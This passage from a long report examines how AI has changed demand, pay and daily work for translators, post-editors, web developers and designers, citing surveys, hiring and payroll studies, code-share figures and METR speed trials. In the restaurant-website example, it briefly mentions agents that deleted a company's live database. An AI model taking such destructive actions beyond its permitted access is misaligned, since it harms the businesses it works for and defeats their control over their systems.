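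- In Belgium in the same year, half of the freelancers offered it. Among those who did and who gave a figure, it averaged 27% of their workload.
- In Quebec at the end of 2025, more translators agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translation to post-editing, as Bowker and Rodrigues found.

Translation companies in China report a much higher share of post-editing, at 40% of tasks. Peng took this figure, mentioned earlier, from a 2026 report on the country's translation industry. Post-editing makes up more than half of the tasks that companies don't fully automate (about 40 out of 70).

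The Chinese report counts companies' tasks, whereas the European surveys ask individuals, many of whom work directly for clients. Post-editing comes mostly from agencies. In Belgium, 80% of respondents who gave details of their post-editing did it for agencies and 16% for direct clients. The surveys also reach members of professional associations more easily than the people who do the cheapest work, so they may miss some of the people who post-edit most.

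Machines are involved in far more translation than these shares suggest. According to the Chinese report, 99.1% of professional translators now work with them in some way. In Belgium, about four in ten freelancers admitted to at least occasionally using machine translation without telling the client and charging the full translation rate. Several of those who said they never did this still looked at machine output for ideas. Translators who use a machine draft privately keep the time it saves, but when an agency supplies the draft, most of the saving goes to the agency or its client as a lower rate.

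### What translators think of the job now

In *Love's labour's found?*, Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026) used an October 2023 survey to examine the working lives of 216 freelance translators in the UK. They sorted the respondents' written comments under seven aspects of job quality defined by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, and marked each as positive, neutral or negative.

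| Aspect of the job | Comments | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working hours and flexibility | 272 | 74% | 26% |
| Use of skills and freedom to decide | 174 | 45% | 49% |
| Relations with clients, colleagues and the public | 91 | 25% | 69% |
| Prospects | 451 | 10% | 70% |
| Earnings | 419 | 7% | 80% |
| Physical conditions | 38 | 18% | 82% |
| Pressure of work | 65 | 5% | 89% |

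The original questions were not written around these seven aspects, so people commented on whatever mattered to them, and those with a complaint probably wrote more. Answers to direct questions were less negative. Just over half were satisfied with their working conditions and 69% found the work fulfilling, although 72% said conditions had got worse.

Adjusted to a full working week, the translators' median profit was £28,125 a year. That was less than the median salary at the time for people in the UK without a degree, which was £29,500, even though 93% of the translators had one.

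It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. When respondents explained why they were unhappy with their income, they mentioned technology only five times. A shrinking market and less work accounted for almost half of the negative answers. AI may be one reason the market was shrinking, but respondents also mentioned Brexit and the cost of living, and ChatGPT was then less than a year old.

*Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 381 survey responses from members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, collected in August and September 2024. It scored each aspect of working life from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. Overall quality of working life was 3.58, slightly above the 3.43 that British academics had scored in 2019. But the translators felt they had less control over their work than the academics did (2.91 against 3.45).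 Their average response to the statement that they enjoyed post-editing was 2.36, below neutral.

Members who did more post-editing felt that their work used less of their skill, gave them less control and paid less fairly. Their general wellbeing was also lower. These members were more positive about translation technology, so dislike of the software doesn't explain their unhappiness.

Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that current post-editing practices are damaging translators' working lives, but their survey can't establish this because it compares different people at one moment. Translators with more direct clients were less willing to post-edit and also felt better paid and more in control, so part of the apparent effect of post-editing may come from depending on agencies. Translators who are short of work may also accept more post-editing and be unhappy mainly about the shortage.

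### Translators who welcome the tools

A minority of the institute's members were hopeful about AI or technology in general. One member with 35 years' experience called technology a tool and not a threat. Mao and Zheng's study includes many more hopeful translators, partly because of who it covers. They interviewed 41 translators in spring 2025, 39 of them Chinese, and then analysed survey answers from 268 others, most of whom worked between English and Chinese. They excluded 84 people who didn't use generative AI from the main analysis.

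Of the 41 interviewees, 26 said AI had hardly changed their professional identity, ten felt it had weakened that identity, and five were redefining their profession around AI. Some described themselves as translators with wings, or as a whole team in one person. Beginners more often felt diminished and used terms like "brick carriers" and "word babysitters". Among the institute's UK members, however, newer translators were more willing to take on post-editing than those with over ten years' experience. They may accept this work more readily because they have fewer alternatives, even if they feel it teaches them little.

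Many of Mao and Zheng's interviewees decided for themselves when to use AI. They could choose the model, specify a style, ask for another version, or write the sentence themselves, whereas an agency's post-editor usually receives one draft and a deadline. This difference in control probably explains much of the contrast with the British survey, although the two groups also differ in country, languages and attitude to AI. Not all translators are enthusiastic, even about tools they can choose. Rivas Ginel and Moorkens surveyed 252 professionals for *Translators’ trust and distrust in the times of GenAI* and found that they generally had little trust in generative AI for the core tasks of translation.

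Respondents who rated themselves as better at using and checking AI were slightly less likely to say that it made their work less satisfying. The correlation was −0.25, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Mao and Zheng's full statistical model explained only 8.5% of the differences in dissatisfaction between respondents. Learning to use AI well may make the work more pleasant, but people who already like it are also more likely to learn.

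Liking the tools did not protect anyone from lower pay either. About half of the interviewees reported falling rates, tighter deadlines or less work. One told a client who asked that they had used AI, and was paid less for the job.

### New tasks, and whether they pay

Terminology work has grown. Someone has to decide what a company calls each product in every language, and keep a list that both the software and the translators follow. Quality checking now includes judging whether a text is safe to publish after little or no human editing. Adaptation, or localisation, means changing the content to suit another country, for instance by replacing a joke or redesigning a screen to fit longer words. CIOL lists terminology and localisation among the growing roles for linguists, along with managing language projects, advising on culture and managing the risks of AI-generated text. CIOL based the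 list on a strategy meeting rather than on a count of jobs or fees.

Revision, which means checking other people's translations, is an older form of quality work with known rates. Belgian agencies that paid for it by the word offered about €0.03, against €0.10 for translation, so a reviser had to work 3.3 times as fast as a translator to earn the same. The Czech subtitler would need the same speed-up. Direct clients paid revisers about €0.05 a word in 2018 and €0.03 in 2024. Hourly rates were better, at around €33–38 from agencies for the most common language pairs. More checking therefore doesn't necessarily bring in as much as the translation it replaces.

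Companies seem to have found new business more easily than freelancers have. In a reader poll in Slator's *Data-for-Ai as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators*, 64% said language services had become a smaller share of their company's business in 2025. One growing line of business is preparing data for AI developers. Some of the institute's UK members were also considering this work, though many of their colleagues blamed AI for their shortage of translation jobs. Other members were looking at teaching, copywriting or retail.

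None of these surveys followed the same translators over time, so they can't measure how much of the lost income the new tasks replace. Some of the British freelancers who were content with their earnings said this was because they also had a pension, a partner's salary or another job. Radosh used to receive about four job requests a month from universities, museums and other clients, but in 2025 she received about one a month. She has taken a part-time book-keeping job for a charity.

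## What has happened to the demand for web developers and designers?

Web developers and designers have kept more of their work than translators have. In the United States, the number of people who design websites and apps is still growing, the number of graphic designers has fallen slightly, and jobs that involve coding are growing more slowly than before ChatGPT. Beginners have done much worse than workers in these jobs overall. But almost all the evidence about beginners concerns software developers, a far larger occupation that statisticians count separately from web developers. There is little recent research on designers at any level of experience.

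### Jobs, pay and forecasts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes separate figures for each of these occupations. The table's job count and forecast for graphic designers come from the bureau's previous round of projections, which O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends* reprints next to the state's own figures.

| Occupation | Jobs | Median pay of employees, May 2025 | Projected growth over ten years |
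| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web developers | 87,400 (2025) | $92,650 | 4% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 132,700 (2025) | $104,000 | 6% |
| Graphic designers | 265,900 (2024) | $62,960 | 2% |
| Software developers and testers | – | $134,040 | – |
| All occupations | – | $50,980 | 3% |

Employment has risen for interface designers but fallen for graphic designers. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists 128,900 interface designers in 2024, 2.9% more than a year earlier. Graphic designers held 270,900 jobs in 2022, according to O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends*, and 1.8% fewer in 2024. Changes this small may partly reflect revisions to the estimates.

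Employers expect demand for the two occupations to diverge further. Nossi College's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of over 1,000 employers in 55 countries, which ranked graphic designer as the 11th fastest-declining job up to 2030 and interface designer among the growing ones. Employers may not act on these expectations. The college, which teaches design, also cites the bureau's view that AI may reduce companies' need for freelance graphic designers. That loss would be hard to see in pay statistics, which leave out the self-employed.

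The Bureau of Labor Statistics has become less optimistic about web developers and interface designers, whom it also forecasts as a single group. It expected the group to grow by 16% between 2022 and 2032, a figure CareerFitter's *Web Developers* still shows. The forecast fell to 8% for 2023 to 2033, according to MyFuture's *Web Developers*, and is now 5% for 2025 to 2035. Because the forecast halved from one edition to the next, it is a rough guide at best. The bureau still expects online shopping to create work for the group, but warns that AI may slow the growth by making these workers more productive and by letting people in other occupations do basic web development themselves.

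Pay shows no sign of collapse. MyFuture's older profile gives web developers a median of $84,960, so the 2025 figure is 9% higher.

### Freelance work after the first AI tools

Freelance platforms recorded a drop in demand much sooner than official statistics could have. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for software, app and web development on a large platform fell by about 21% compared with posts for "manual-intensive" jobs.

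The "manual" jobs include office administration, video work and audio work, so the label is loose, since people mostly do these jobs at a computer. The study uses them as the unaffected group in a difference-in-differences comparison because ChatGPT could do little of this work at the time. AI can now edit video and handle much office administration, so anyone repeating the study today would need a different comparison group.

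The method is less reliable for coding than for most kinds of work. Companies had hired programmers unusually fast during the pandemic and were cutting back by 2022. If the cutbacks reduced demand for freelance programmers but not for video editors, the 21% would reflect both the cutbacks and ChatGPT.

The 21% figure also covers apps and other software, not just websites. Qiao, Rui and Xiong found that freelance web developers gained work after ChatGPT's release. In Demirci, Hannane and Zhu's data, the coding and writing jobs that remained were more complex and better paid, so some of the missing posts were probably small jobs that clients could now do themselves.

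For designers, the important change was the public release of image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2 in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that posts for graphic design and 3D modelling then fell by about 17%, again compared with manual-intensive jobs. Those early generators garbled lettering and were poor at keeping a character or logo the same from one image to the next, which limited what clients could do without a designer. Current systems are much better at both. The 17% is therefore a poor guide to demand in 2026, and the official counts of graphic designers run only to 2024.

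### Fewer openings for junior developers

Employers have also become choosier about which software developers they hire. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) used a database of nearly all US online job advertisements to compare junior and senior software developer vacancies over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed a vacancy as junior if it asked for up to three years' experience and senior if it asked for four or more.

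Vacancies fell for both junior and more senior roles, but junior ones fell by 14–15% more. The gap appeared almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. There was no clear change at that date for mechanical engineers, whose work AI could do much less of.

Employers also asked for more experience in general. The average requirement rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years in the same quarter of 2023. Westby and colleagues calculated what the average would have been if the mix of advertised job titles had stayed the same and only the experience required for each title had changed. They found that employers asking for more experience for the same title, such as "software engineer", accounted for almost the whole increase. Changes in the mix of titles, such as more advertisements for "lead" engineers, explained only about 0.01 years.

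The rise in experience requirements overlaps with the fall in junior vacancies. Suppose employers post 100 junior and 100 senior advertisements, then change eight of the junior ones from three years' experience to four, which makes them senior. There are now 92 junior advertisements and 108 senior ones, so junior vacancies have fallen by 15% relative to senior ones, although the number of jobs is the same. New graduates are shut out of those eight jobs just as if they had been cut, but some of the 14–15% fall may reflect work that companies still want done by more experienced people.

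Junior vacancies fell even when they required AI skills such as machine learning, from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 in October 2024, a drop of 46%. (The paper gives 86% because it divides the drop by the later figure.) Senior vacancies requiring such skills fell by about 9%. These are skills for building AI systems, though, and a developer who uses a chatbot to write code may have none of them.

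Westby and colleagues put web developers and interface designers in a group of other computer occupations, which they used as a check, rather than in their main comparison. Junior software vacancies did 11–13% worse than junior vacancies in that group. But the same calculation implies that junior vacancies in the group also fell by about 14% relative to senior ones. Web developers make up a small part of the group, so their figure could be quite different. Still, the result suggests that beginners were having trouble across computing, including in jobs where AI wrote less of the code.

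### Young developers on company payrolls

Unlike vacancies, which only show that employers intend to hire, payroll records show who has a job. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The first version of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The study follows the same companies throughout, so the fall doesn't come from ADP losing clients.

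Older developers did not share this loss. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, still showed large declines for developers under 26 and modest declines for the next-youngest groups. The older groups had more developers than when ChatGPT came out.

The revised study has a very similar figure, 19%, but it compares young workers' employment across all occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) sorted the occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, using scores that Eloundou and colleagues obtained from GPT-4. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three fifths. In July 2025,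 this gap was 15%.

The 19% is a shortfall relative to other young workers, and it covers customer service staff and many others as well as developers. The nearly 20% is an actual fall in the number of young developers. People often quote the two figures as if they were one finding.

Young workers have lost out mainly because companies are hiring fewer of them. Departures also fell, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. A developer who already had a job in 2022 was therefore much safer than one who graduated in 2024.

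The main payroll sample contains only full-time employees and few companies with fewer than ten staff, so it misses freelance web developers and most small design studios. The pattern is also stronger in ADP's records than in the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points at ADP's clients, but by only two points in a large government survey, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures are much closer for professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. Many developers work in those industries, so the payroll figures are probably more reliable for them than for young workers in general.

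### Did the fall begin before ChatGPT?

The main rival explanation is that AI arrived just as the market for programmers was turning down for other reasons. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that will earn money only years later, as many software projects do. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and had more staff than they needed. When a company stops hiring, its existing staff keep their jobs but it employs no new graduates, so an ordinary slowdown can look like AI replacing beginners.

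In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) offered interest rates as an alternative explanation to AI for the decline. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) concluded, as their title states, that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. If that is right, AI cannot have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by adding a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. The estimated loss for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 18 percentage points with or without it. But the test may miss what the 2022 increases did to software companies, because the measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods.

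They also removed computer occupations and then technology firms from the data, and the pattern held both times. That is good evidence that young people in exposed jobs outside technology are struggling too. But the test leaves out developers, so it doesn't settle what happened to them. Developers may have suffered first from high interest rates, the end of the hiring boom and a 2022 change in US tax law that stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, and later from AI as well.

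During the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed jobs pulled ahead of those in the least exposed by about 13 percentage points compared with 2018–19. They have since fallen back by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. If the market were only returning to normal, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points, and the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

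The early part of that decline still probably owes little to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues included their fullest set of controls, the losses became statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier ones were likely due to other causes. This is a problem for Westby and colleagues, whose main comparison ends in late 2023. The gap they found opened within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before most companies could have learned how much junior work it would save them. Some may have cut junior hiring in anticipation, but a technology slump explains such a quick drop at least as well. The comparison with mechanical engineers can't rule out a slump, because they had no similar hiring boom to recover from.

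Two other explanations remain possible. The pandemic may have harmed students' education, leading employers to value new graduates less. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point loss fell to about nine points. But AI may be best at the knowledge that universities teach, in which case this adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Remote work may also have reduced junior hiring, because it makes beginners harder to train. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found the link.

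### Companies that bought an AI coding assistant

All these studies compare occupations or levels of experience, and none has data on which employers used AI. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used records of which companies bought GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as developers type. (This is not the Microsoft chatbot in Tomlinson and colleagues' study.) They followed 5,425 large companies from 2021 to June 2025, using LinkedIn profiles to track each company's hires and departures.

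Companies that bought Copilot went on to employ 1.8% more software engineers, but they were already growing before they bought it, so simply comparing them with non-buyers would have been misleading.

Raymond and Dillon therefore used the timing of contract reviews. All the companies already paid for GitHub's ordinary service for storing and managing code, under contracts with review dates set before Copilot went on sale. GitHub's sales staff could also offer Copilot at a review, so a company with an early review date was likely to get it sooner, for reasons unrelated to how many people the company planned to hire. The review date is an instrumental variable, like the one in Llanos-Paredes and Frey's study of Google Translate.

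A year after a review, companies were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot, and their hiring of technical staff was about 8% lower (0.087 on a logarithmic scale). Dividing 0.087 by 0.193 gives 0.45, or a 36% fall in hiring at the companies that bought Copilot because of the review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%, while hiring of junior staff who look after computer systems and networks, and write less code, did not change. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that more people were leaving.

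This is the strongest evidence that AI itself reduces hiring, because every company faced the same interest rates whatever its review date. But the 36% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 65%, so the true effect could be small. The method also assumes that a review affects hiring only through Copilot, which would be wrong if companies used the review to reconsider their whole budget for software and staff.

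A 36% fall in hiring reduces the number of jobs by much less than 36%. Suppose a company has 100 developers, loses 15 a year and normally replaces them all. If it hires 36% fewer, it hires about ten and ends the year with about 95 developers. The loss builds up slowly and affects almost only people looking for work.

The companies in the study had 8,292 employees on average. Web developers who build sites for restaurants and dentists work in a different market. Their clients may have no technical staff, and AI may replace the whole commission rather than one junior developer.

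### Slower growth in coding jobs

Hiring can fall at companies that adopt AI while the total number of jobs keeps rising, if cheaper software leads other companies to order more of it. TPRI (2026), a Boston University research group, argues that this has happened. It says AI has made software cheaper and better, and people want so much more of it that both the demand for developers and the number of developers have risen. In the terms used earlier, the price elasticity of demand is above one.

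Coding jobs have grown since ChatGPT's release, but more slowly than before. Two economists at the US Federal Reserve used a monthly household survey to count workers in occupations for which programming is an important skill (Crane and Soto, 2026, *AI and Coder Employment*). The group makes up about 3.7% of US workers. Its growth rate has nearly halved since ChatGPT's release, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

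Crane and Soto then asked how much of the slowdown came from coders working in industries that were slowing. They calculated how many coders there would be if coders had stayed a fixed share of the workforce in every industry. If an industry's workforce shrinks by 5%, for example, its number of coders should also fall by 5%, and any further loss must come from something that affects coders specifically. After this adjustment, annual growth in coder employment was still about three percentage points lower than before ChatGPT. The adjustment would not remove the effects of a boom in which companies of every kind hired too many programmers, so part of the three points may have nothing to do with AI.

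The growth in the number of coders is not enough to support TPRI's argument that AI raised demand, because the number was already growing quickly before ChatGPT. TPRI would also need evidence that the number would have grown less without AI. Crane and Soto's results so far suggest the opposite, but they expect any increase in demand to take longer to appear than the savings in labour, because businesses need time to develop new products.

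Crane and Soto's group includes web developers, but the survey counts them in the same category as computer scientists. That category covers roughly two million people, perhaps one in twenty of them web developers, so a boom or a collapse in web development would barely show in its figures.

Sources differ even on whether the number of coding jobs has risen or fallen. ADP Research reported that the United States had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, while the household survey shows coding jobs growing. The survey includes freelancers and a wider range of occupations, which may explain some of the difference.

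Studies of unemployment find little effect from AI. *Labor market impacts of AI*, a March 2026 paper by Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, reports only limited effects on employment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calculates that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. There could still be fewer openings for beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the people in the Stanford payroll data, so even a large loss of jobs among them hardly changes the average. A graduate who wanted to write software but took a job in a shop also does not count as unemployed.

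In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) treat software as the best test of whether AI replaces workers, because AI has advanced furthest in that field. The evidence fits their claim that AI hasn't replaced software engineers, but their claim that it won't is a forecast. Most of the detailed studies of hiring cover a period when AI suggested code for a person to accept or reject. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025. Since then, AI agents have become able to complete software tasks that would take a skilled developer a day or more.

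## How has the work of web developers and designers changed?

Web developers write much less code by hand than they did two years ago. AI agents, language models that can carry out a task over many steps, now write code, run it and fix many of their own mistakes. Developers spend more time working out what clients need and checking the agents' work. Designers are making a similar shift away from producing images and layouts, though researchers have measured it much less. Some small business owners can now build a simple website without a developer.

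### One website from brief to launch

Suppose a restaurant orders a site with a menu, a booking form and gift vouchers sold online. In the earlier pricing example, a small business site took 40 hours before AI and 20 hours with it. The hours in this table are invented to show where such a saving could come from.

| Step | Hours before AI | Hours with agents | What a person still does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
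| Requirements | 6 | 5 | Finds out what the owner wants |
| Layout | 6 | 4 | Chooses between versions and adjusts them |
| Code | 14 | 2 | Reads the parts where a mistake would be costly |
| Testing | 4 | 2 | Checks that the site does what the owner meant |
| Accessibility | 2 | 1 | Tries the site the way a disabled visitor would |
| Security | 2 | 2 | Limits what the site stores and what the agent can reach |
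| Hosting | 2 | 1 | Holds the accounts, pays the bills and keeps backups |
| Client changes | 4 | 3 | Works out what else each change affects |

An agent can turn meeting notes into a plan and list the questions that nobody asked. But the client may not have decided on the answers, such as whether a guest who cancels on the day gets a refund, and clients are often less clear than they think. In *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, the blogger fffej describes asking a colleague to put a case study on the web. The colleague published fffej's email as a downloadable file.

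An agent can lay out several working versions of a page within minutes. The developer or designer picks one, perhaps knowing that most visitors to a restaurant's site only want the menu and the phone number. The agent then writes the pages, the booking form and the database behind it. The developer closely reads the code that takes payments and may only skim the rest.

Agents can also test a site by opening it in a browser and making trial bookings. But these tests depend on how the agent interpreted the brief. If it wrongly assumed that the restaurant opens on Mondays, its tests will pass when the site accepts Monday bookings.

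Accessibility means making the site usable for people with disabilities. Software can calculate whether text stands out enough from its background (international guidelines set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text), and an agent can write the image descriptions that blind visitors hear. A person still has to find out whether those descriptions help visitors choose a meal.

Code is least secure when nobody reads it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a dataset from open-source developers who let a tool record their work with agents. Code that the developers accepted from an unsupervised agent introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code people wrote alone. The developers volunteered, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. The developer of a small site can reduce the risk by using an established payment company, so the site never handles card numbers.

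An agent can put the site online, but if it has full access to the live site, it can also damage it. In a few widely shared stories, poorly supervised agents deleted a company's live database. If the owner wants to close on Tuesdays after the launch, the agent can change the opening hours in a minute, but someone has to remember the guests who have already booked a table for a Tuesday.

In this example, coding falls from 35% of the hours to 10%. An agent that wrote perfect code instantly would save only two more hours out of 20.

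### How much code AI writes, and what that measures

Several large companies now say that AI writes most of their new code. Google's chief executive put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reported 65% the same month. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

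Other figures suggest that AI's share is smaller outside these companies but growing fast. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that other developers can review before accepting it. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

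These figures measure different things. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share of code at 90% or more, but that figure includes experimental code and short scripts that never reach a product. Some engineers report 100% for their own code. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying he submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude.

The share also doesn't measure how much work is left for people. A developer who used to write 1,000 lines a week could reach 80% by writing 200 lines and leaving 800 to AI, which would replace most of their typing. They could also reach 80% by still writing 1,000 lines and having AI add another 4,000, which would replace none of it.

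Anthropic's figures look more like the second case. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times the engineer's 2024 output. Engineers probably aren't typing more than they used to, because Claude's share is higher than 80%, the company can't trace everything Claude writes, and other software generates some of the rest. But Claude's share of the code doesn't mean that four-fifths of the engineers' work has gone.

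Counting code can also overstate progress, since an agent may write 300 lines where a careful developer would have written 100. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In its poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude, and the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that tracking AI's share of merged code still has some value, because that share is easier to measure than speed.

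### From more code to finished software

Counting the finished software that developers produce is a better way to judge the tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table compares the output of developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from automatic suggestions to agents that work alone, with an estimate of what they would have produced without AI.

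| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Published versions of software ("releases") | 1.3 |

Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The main pattern is also hard to explain by busy periods, because they should raise releases along with everything else.

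They explain the pattern by how poorly code substitutes for the human effort that comes after it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. The estimate here is 0.25. If code and human effort matter equally and both start at 1, this value gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption, but output has a ceiling with any weights until people review code faster or AI takes over some of the reviewing.

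Companies show a similar pattern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used a difference-in-differences design to compare earlier and later adopters of AI among 718 companies. Agents increased the number of lines of code by 30% but did not clearly increase the number of completed tasks, and the results rule out an increase in tasks of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. The increase in code was much smaller than on GitHub, probably in part because some engineers at companies that have adopted agents rarely use them.

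At Meta, changes to the code of internal systems rose by 220% in a year, while new or improved features that reached users rose by 36%. Serious technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing them rose by 70%. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, takes these internal figures from a Reuters investigation, which bdnews24 carried as *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). The investigation also describes upheaval at the company, with employees rebelling against the plan to replace staff with AI. This upheaval may have caused some of the incidents.

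### Does AI make developers faster?

The best-known experiments on developers' speed come from METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems. Its first trial ran from February to June 2025 and found that AI made developers slower. The 16 participants did 246 tasks on open-source projects with which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developer and blogger Willison pointed out the gap between how much time participants thought AI had saved and what METR measured.

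That result is now out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could do ones that take a person 12 hours. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
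| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR warns against relying on the newer estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

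Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each. The average time falls from 10 hours to 6.2, a saving of 38%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%. The experiment also underestimates the saving if the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

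This bias depends on developers being roughly right about where AI helps. They misjudged this in the first trial, and some may avoid working by hand because it is tedious, even when it isn't much slower. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Still, METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

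Agents also made it harder to measure time. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looked quicker than it was.

### Why software engineers still have jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI hasn't replaced software engineers because writing code was never most of the job. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can vouch for. AI has made building much faster, but they think it has left the other two parts largely unchanged, because people have to understand the client's needs and answer for the result.

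They cite a 2019 review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, the most a developer could gain is:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent coding)

This gives a speedup of between 1.1 and 2.6 times. A developer who works 2.6 times as fast hasn't been replaced, but a company with a fixed amount of work would need far fewer developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about jobs therefore also depends on their expectation that people will buy much more software as it gets cheaper.

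They also point out that few companies blame AI in mandatory layoff notices. New York State added an AI checkbox to its notices in March 2025. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. This is weak evidence about demand, because companies fill in the form themselves and, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, AI mostly affects jobs by slowing hiring.

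Newer agents are also starting to do some of the checking. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged the results. People still have to handle the failures, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. But the last part of the job is shrinking faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests.

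They expect the first part to survive because people move on to harder decisions once AI can make the easy ones. That is plausible at a bank or a software company, which always has another system to plan. But a restaurant needs only one website, and once an agent can make sensible choices about booking forms, the owner may have no harder decisions to bring to a developer.

### When the client builds the site

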